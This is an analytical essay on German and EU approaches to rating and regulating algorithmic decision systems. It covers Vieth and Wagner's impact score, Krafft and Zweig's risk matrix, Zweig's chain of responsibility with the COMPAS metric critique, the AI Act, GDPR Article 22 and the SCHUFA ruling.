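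All seven criteria count equally, and points on one can make up for a lack of points on another. Suppose a small employer's hiring software rejects nearly every disabled applicant, but there are plenty of other employers, a manager can overrule the software and nobody has adapted to it. The software gets 2 points for discrimination and possibly none for anything else, which would put it below telematics insurance. Power can also count twice, since a monopoly usually makes people dependent too. In the foreword, Müller-Eiselt and Lischka call the seven criteria independent of one another, which is hard to accept for power and dependence.

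Some criteria also don't specify what the rater should assess. For policing, Vieth and Wagner score people's dependence on security, although the police could drop the software and plan patrols as they did before. Scoring dependence on the software instead would lower A2 from 2 to 0 and the total to 8.5. For self-determination, they consider the officers who use the software in the policing case, but the insurer's customers in the telematics case. If an app set the discount without anyone reviewing it, SE1 for telematics could equally be 2, which would raise the total to 4.5. They also treat the tariff as voluntary when they score its reach, although they warned earlier that young drivers who need the discount may have no real choice. Adding a point for that would bring the total to 5.5.

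With these changes, policing, at 8.5, still scores well above telematics, at 5.5, but platform work, at 9.5, would move above policing. So the method separates the extremes fairly reliably if they pass the filters, but the order of cases with closer scores depends heavily on who does the scoring.

Finally, the score is meant to capture benefits as well as harms, but the criteria mostly describe harms. K3 concerns how far a process could disadvantage people. Vieth and Wagner nevertheless gave policing software 2 points on K3 partly because it might reduce discrimination, which a rater following the criterion's wording would not count.

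### What the authors say in its defence

Vieth and Wagner anticipated part of this criticism. They write that the score is only relative, so one can use it to compare two processes but not to declare everything above 6 especially important. Yet they call 10.5 out of 14 very high without comparing it to any other process's score, and their English summary suggests that raters might filter out processes below 3, although it adds that others may set a different threshold. Near such a threshold, a half-point disagreement can decide whether anyone looks at a system.

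They also say the score cannot replace a thorough review. They imagine a check of two or three pages, similar to one the Danish Institute for Human Rights offers companies, and users can add criteria they find missing. This responds well to complaints that the method is crude, but it helps less with the problem of missing information, because a system that wrongly gets a low score may never reach the thorough review.

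Their most interesting reply is that disagreement between raters is useful. They suggest having several people with different backgrounds score the same process in a workshop and compare their answers, since only disagreement shows the range of options. In the telematics case, for example, a rater who gives 0 for self-determination and one who gives 2 will soon discover that they were thinking of different people. But this works only if the raters publish the seven component scores with their reasons, because a total of 5.5 alone doesn't show where they disagreed or why. If the purpose is to bring out disagreement, the total to one decimal place is perhaps the least useful thing the method produces.

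### The risk matrix of Krafft and Zweig

The German consumer federation vzbv (2017) quoted a definition of algorithmic decision-making that begins with the same words as Vieth and Wagner's, but it later published a different way of grading systems. In *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, Krafft and Zweig (2019) place each system in a matrix according to how much harm wrong decisions could do and how easily people can get a second assessment from a competing system or a human.

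Harm consists of the total harm to individuals and any further harm to society. The paper's example is the software that assigns airline seats. A survey found that Ryanair seated 35 percent of customers apart from their group if they did not pay extra, against an average of 18 percent across airlines. For each passenger this is merely annoying. But the Royal Aeronautical Society pointed out that in an evacuation, separated families move towards each other, possibly against the flow, and hold everyone up. Examining the seating software alone would not have revealed this danger.

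A system's position in the matrix determines which of five classes it falls into, and each class adds duties to those of the classes below it. Krafft and Zweig illustrate the first four classes with recommendation systems, which may use much the same technology.

| Class | Main requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, except a check if someone suspects a problem | Clothing advertisements |
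| 1 | Access for outside testing, and disclosure of the learning method and quality measure | Google search with little personalisation |
| 2 | Disclosure of the kinds of data used, and quality claims that others can check | Job advertisements |
| 3 | Full access for inspectors, and only explainable methods | Choosing who sees which election advertisement |
| 4 | No learning system, unless its benefits provably outweigh the risk | – |

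This improves on the score in two ways. A class has definite consequences, whereas an operator can't tell from a TWP of 7.5 what to do. Krafft and Zweig also treat missing information in the opposite way from the score. The assessor must assume the worst case as long as little is known about a system, so an operator gains by letting outsiders check it. Krafft and Zweig put Google's search engine in class 1 only because more than 4,000 volunteers had donated their search results in 2017, which showed that Google hardly personalised them.

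The two methods also lead to different treatment of telematics insurance. Vieth and Wagner might skip it, but Krafft and Zweig want insurers to provide permanent access for testing whether the software discriminates. They agree that customers can still choose an ordinary tariff, but write that a ban might become necessary if that choice disappeared.

Placing a system in the matrix also takes subjective judgement, and Krafft and Zweig admit that people with different views will put the same system in different places. They too recommend workshops, though theirs should end in broad agreement. In the matrix, a benefit can offset harm. It can justify a learning system in class 4, and Krafft and Zweig expect that the Chinese government would rate its planned citizen score as less risky because it sees a great benefit to society. Unlike Vieth and Wagner's TWP, the matrix does not make a large possible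 benefit a reason in itself to examine a system more closely.

There is also no evidence that the matrix grew out of the score. Krafft and Zweig cite two other Impuls papers, Zweig's own on sources of error and Dreyer and Schulz's on data protection, but they attribute the matrix to three years of their own research. An early version appears in a handout that Zweig prepared at the Algorithm Accountability Lab for a Bundestag commission. The handout's reading list includes Zweig's Impuls paper but not Vieth and Wagner's.

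### From criticality levels to the AI Act

In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that the German government had appointed in 2018, proposed five levels of "criticality" for algorithmic systems, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Systems on level 1 need no special rules. Level 2 brings duties such as transparency and a published risk assessment, level 3 can add approval before use, and level 4 can add continuous supervision through a live interface. Level 5 means a complete or partial ban. The government was slow to respond. In a review the following spring, the consumer federation vzbv (2020) saw no plans for a centre of technical expertise to help the existing authorities supervise such systems.

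Both the levels and the TWP are based on the idea that scrutiny should grow with the possible effect. This idea is too common to prove a connection between them. European law, for example, had long graded medical devices by risk.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also grades systems by risk. It bans some practices, sets extensive requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency about certain others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. The bans have applied since February 2025. Most of the high-risk requirements were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

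The Act lists high-risk uses instead of adding up points. This makes the result easier to predict, but a use can escape if it is missing from the list. For three of the four worked examples, the outcome roughly fits the TWP. Spell-checking is not on the list. Software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour, or monitors their performance, is high-risk. Pricing by individual risk is high-risk in life and health insurance but not in motor insurance.

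Predictive policing is the exception. The Act bans forecasts that a particular person will commit a crime if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits, and it lists other assessments of a person's risk of offending as high-risk. Neither rule covers a burglary forecast for a map square that uses no data about individuals. A strict reading of the second filter would exclude much the same systems. Predictive policing, which has the highest score of the four cases, can therefore fall outside the high-risk duties.

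## Where errors arise and who is responsible for them

Vieth and Wagner's score helps a regulator decide which system to examine. The examiner then has to find the mistake and the person who should correct it. Katharina Zweig addressed this problem in *Wo Maschinen irren können*, the fourth Impuls paper.

Zweig leads the Algorithm Accountability Lab in Kaiserslautern. In slides for a graduation ceremony in January 2018, the lab drew how a system is made and used as a chain of "linked responsibilities" with seven steps (Algorithm Accountability Lab, 2018). In the drawing, several algorithms and data collections lead into one system, because a data scientist usually picks from what other people have already built.

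| Step | Who usually does it | What can go wrong | How the error would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the algorithm | Researchers | The method does not find the best solution | Other researchers check it |
| Implementation | Computer scientists | The code contains a mistake | Tests with known answers |
| Collecting data | Institutions, companies | The records miss part of what happened | Comparison with another source |
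| Selecting data | Data scientists | Some groups are missing | Worse results for those groups |
| Choosing the method | Data scientists | The wrong kind of mistake counts as cheap | Recalculation with another measure |
| Interpreting the result | Data scientists, users of the score | A user reads too much into a number | Asking users what they think it means |
| Action | Institutions, companies | The response does harm | Later events, if anyone can observe them |

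### Frau Müller's hormones

Zweig's handout for the Bundestag commission on artificial intelligence uses an invented example to illustrate the whole chain. In it, a biologist discovers that two hormones in the blood, "Sanftosan" and "Kriminolin", largely predict who becomes a criminal. The Algorithm Accountability Lab plots the levels of convicted criminals and innocent citizens and asks readers to draw a straight line between the two groups. A common learning method, the support vector machine, does something similar. Readers then check which side of their line a Frau Müller falls on.

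Mistakes in the first two steps are relatively easy to catch, because researchers use the same algorithm on many other problems, and a programmer who has swapped the two hormones will notice when the software misjudges cases with known answers. The researchers' responsibility ends early, since they may have published the method years before anyone thought of measuring Kriminolin.

Errors in data collection are harder to detect. The biologist wants to know who commits crimes but only has records of who was convicted, which is a problem of operationalisation. The handout points out that such records omit undiscovered criminals and include innocent people in prison. Testing the line on more conviction records won't reveal this problem, because they have the same fault. If the data scientist then selects blood samples only from men, the line may not apply to Frau Müller at all, and a test without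 women won't reveal that either.

Errors can also arise in the next step, the choice of method. Every straight line through the handout's data produces at least four mistakes, and at least three different lines produce exactly four. The choice between these lines can therefore affect which people the software misjudges, even though the number of mistakes is the same.

Counting all mistakes equally is also a moral decision. The English jurist William Blackstone preferred to let ten criminals go rather than imprison one innocent person, and the handout attributes roughly the opposite view to former US vice-president Dick Cheney. To follow Blackstone, a computer could minimise 10 × FP + FN, where FP is the number of innocent people it flags and FN the number of criminals it misses. A dividing line that makes two mistakes of each kind scores 22. One that flags a single innocent person and misses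 eight criminals scores 18, so the computer would choose it despite its nine mistakes. A data scientist can do this calculation but has no special authority to choose the weight of ten. *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen*, by Zweig and Krafft, describes a similar choice between incompatible measures of fairness.

Suppose the software classifies Frau Müller as a criminal because her blood resembles that of convicted people. A hurried official might take this as evidence that she has committed a crime. If the state then locks her up instead of offering her counselling, the result is asymmetric learning, because nobody will find out whether the software was wrong about her.

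### Seventy percent of what?

COMPAS is a real example of an error in the choice of method. Its manufacturer gave its quality as 70 percent, and Krafft and Zweig (2018), in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, got the same figure from the data ProPublica published. They object to what the figure measures.

The measure, called ROC AUC, pairs every person who reoffended with every person who did not, and gives the share of pairs in which the reoffender has the higher score. Guessing would give 50 percent. Krafft and Zweig compare ROC AUC with PPVk, the share of reoffenders among the k people with the highest scores, where k is the number of people in the data who reoffended.

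In one of the papers' examples, 10 of 100 people reoffend. Ranked from the highest score down, they are in places 4, 5, 19, 20, 21, 35, 36, 59, 60 and 66. Pairing each of them with each of the 90 others gives 900 pairs. The reoffender in place 4 has three non-reoffenders ahead, the one in place 66 has 56, and the total for all ten is 270. The reoffender ranks higher in the other 630 pairs, so the ROC AUC is 70 percent. But only two of the ten people with the highest scores reoffended, so the PPVk is 20 percent.

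Krafft and Zweig argue that ROC AUC suits an employer choosing between two candidates for one job, but not a judge, who must decide whether a single defendant's risk is high enough to matter. In the COMPAS data, they found that about 50 percent of the people classed as high risk reoffended. Among those classed as high risk for serious crimes such as assault and robbery, only 20 percent committed one, and Krafft and Zweig think it is wrong to call this group "high risk" at all.

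The figure of 50 percent is hard to reconcile with the much higher rates that Flores and colleagues and ProPublica found in the same data, so Krafft and Zweig must have defined the class or counted reoffending differently. PPVk also tends to fall when a crime is rare, however good the software is. In the example with 100 people, picking ten at random would find one reoffender on average, so the software does twice as well as chance. A court needs to know both the PPVk and how it compares with chance.

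Krafft and Zweig's main point still holds. The manufacturer chose a flattering measure, but a court buying the software could have asked how many people in the high-risk class reoffend. Outsiders with the scores and the outcomes could work this out without seeing any code. Krafft and Zweig think a public body should ensure the software's quality itself before the public has to discover the problem.

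### Everyone did their job

The seven steps help find where an error arose, but they don't always settle who must act. Suppose the police put Frau Müller under surveillance although she has never committed a crime. The clerk recorded the convictions accurately. The data scientist used the only records available and reported the error rate, the ministry bought the most accurate program on offer, and the officer followed instructions. Frau Müller has been wronged, yet each of them can show that they did their job properly.

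People normally hold someone responsible if they could have known of a danger and done something about it. In these projects, different people often have the knowledge and the control. The data supplier knows how the records came about but may not know what they are for. The developer knows the error rate but not how a court will react to a score. The buyer controls how the software is used but may not be allowed to look inside it. The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences (BBAW 2020) wrote that responsibilities become diffuse as the technology grows more complex. According to the handout, though, keeping track of everyone involved is difficult but not impossible.

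The chain also starts too late, because it has no separate step for the decision to look for future criminals by their blood, which was made before anyone collected data. The handout does, however, mention the social question that a system is supposed to answer. Rohde, citing earlier work by Zweig, warned that blaming only the programmers would be too simple, because clients, policymakers and institutions help plan a system and limit what its programmers can do.

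For the other end of the chain, the effects on society, the January slides list the media, society, politics, institutions, companies and the law as possible overseers, each with a question mark.

A reasonable rule would make the institution that acts on the result answer first to the person affected. The institution chose the system, can stop using it, and is often the only participant that person has dealt with. But a small local authority can hardly test a supplier's model, so the rule would work only if suppliers had to hand over their test data and results. Voluntary standards are a weak substitute. Initiative D21, a German network for the digital society, observed in 2019 that nobody could check whether such standards worked, and that penalties require a clear assignment of responsibility.

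### What data protection law could do

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018 and seemed to offer some of this clarity. The foundation commissioned an opinion on it from Dreyer and Schulz (2018), *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?*, which considers how well the regulation protects individuals, groups and society as a whole. The regulation protects individuals more than it protects groups or society.

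Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person contest the decision and have a human look at it. People can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved.

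The word "solely" in the GDPR leaves a large gap. If a bank employee reads a score and then refuses the loan, a human has made the decision, at least on paper, even if that employee has always followed the score. The GDPR also does not cover criminal courts, which come under a separate EU directive, so it would not have applied to a German version of COMPAS.

Even when a decision is fully automated, the person affected can find out only a limited amount about it. A rejected applicant can ask about her own data, but she can't tell from one rejection whether the software rejects women more often than men. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Monitoring algorithmic systems will need more than the EU’s GDPR*, an English summary of the opinion, says the danger lies less in processing data than in the decisions that follow. A law built around data processing is therefore poorly suited to the problem. The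 GDPR does require operators to assess high-risk processing in advance, which comes closer to examining the whole ADM process, but they carry out the assessment themselves and don't have to publish it.

Krüger and Lischka's overview of remedies, *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, goes beyond data protection. Krüger and Lischka, in *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, a related book chapter, divide the work into four fields:

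- whether a system's goals are socially appropriate
- whether the system achieves them, and whether anyone can check and explain this
- whether there is enough variety among systems and operators
- whether the general conditions are right, including the abilities of the state and of individuals

The first field covers whether anyone should be looking for criminals by their blood, a question missing from the start of Zweig's chain. The overview also discusses public oversight, which could find patterns that no single applicant can see. It describes possible remedies but doesn't oblige any authority to adopt them.

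### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU Court of Justice addressed the gap left by "solely" in a case about a refused loan in Germany. SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, had given the lender a poor score for a customer known in the proceedings as OQ. When OQ asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each item secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

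If the court had accepted this, OQ could not have got the score explained, because the lender that took the decision couldn't explain it and SCHUFA, which could, had supposedly decided nothing. On 7 December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case SCHUFA may calculate the score only under one of the article's exceptions, and has to answer questions about the logic behind it. The court also doubted whether the German provision on scoring was a valid exception, but left that question to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

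The ruling handles divided responsibility better than a list of steps does, because its test is who determined the outcome in practice. Oddly, though, whether SCHUFA has taken a decision now depends on how its clients behave, which SCHUFA doesn't control and OQ can hardly prove. A lender that also considers income may have a good argument that it did not draw strongly on the score.

The case also undermines a remark in Zweig's handout, which mentions SCHUFA and motor insurance as examples of scoring with a clear social benefit and clear criteria. The criteria were not clear to OQ, and in 2014 the Federal Court of Justice had allowed SCHUFA to keep its weightings secret.

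In February 2025 the EU court went further in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose assessment had led to a customer being refused a mobile phone contract of about ten euros a month. The company has to explain which personal data it used and how, in a form the customer can understand, and a complicated formula isn't enough. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

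Legislators have been less consistent. The German government proposed new rules for scoring in 2024, but the bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, with national rules due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human review whenever a credit check *involves* automated processing. This avoids the problem with "solely" and puts the duty on the lender. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier to rely on the contract exception in Article 22. The AI Act divides duties between the providers of high-risk systems and those who use them.

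Compensation remains harder to get. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove. The new Product Liability Directive applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not cover a wrongly refused loan.

### Who used the paper

As an expert member of the Bundestag commission, Zweig was in a good position to spread these ideas. The paper is first on the handout's reading list. According to the handout, the only ADM systems that are really problematic are those that learn from data and decide about people. The project's own target was broader, and Lischka and Klingel found plenty wrong with France's APB, which learned nothing from data. The handout is good evidence that the paper's subject reached the commission, but not that it changed the commission's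 recommendations.

On 24 May 2018, Zweig also spoke in Stuttgart to a working group on legal technology and the justice system. *HAL übernehmen Sie!* (Zweig 2018) presented the case for machines too, citing a study in which judges took fewer risks on early release the longer they had gone without a break. Other researchers had disputed that study because the order of the cases was not random.

Much of the paper's traceable use is by Zweig and her collaborators. Krafft and Zweig cite it in 2018 for the growing signs of errors in ADM systems, and again in 2019. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner cite it independently in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022), a study of responsibility in organisations that includes a practical guide to assigning it.

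The Bertelsmann Stiftung continued to work on the question in its *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung* (2020), a guide for public authorities that describes eleven roles in three phases: planning, development and use. Because the guide begins with planning, it includes the people who decide whether to have a system at all.
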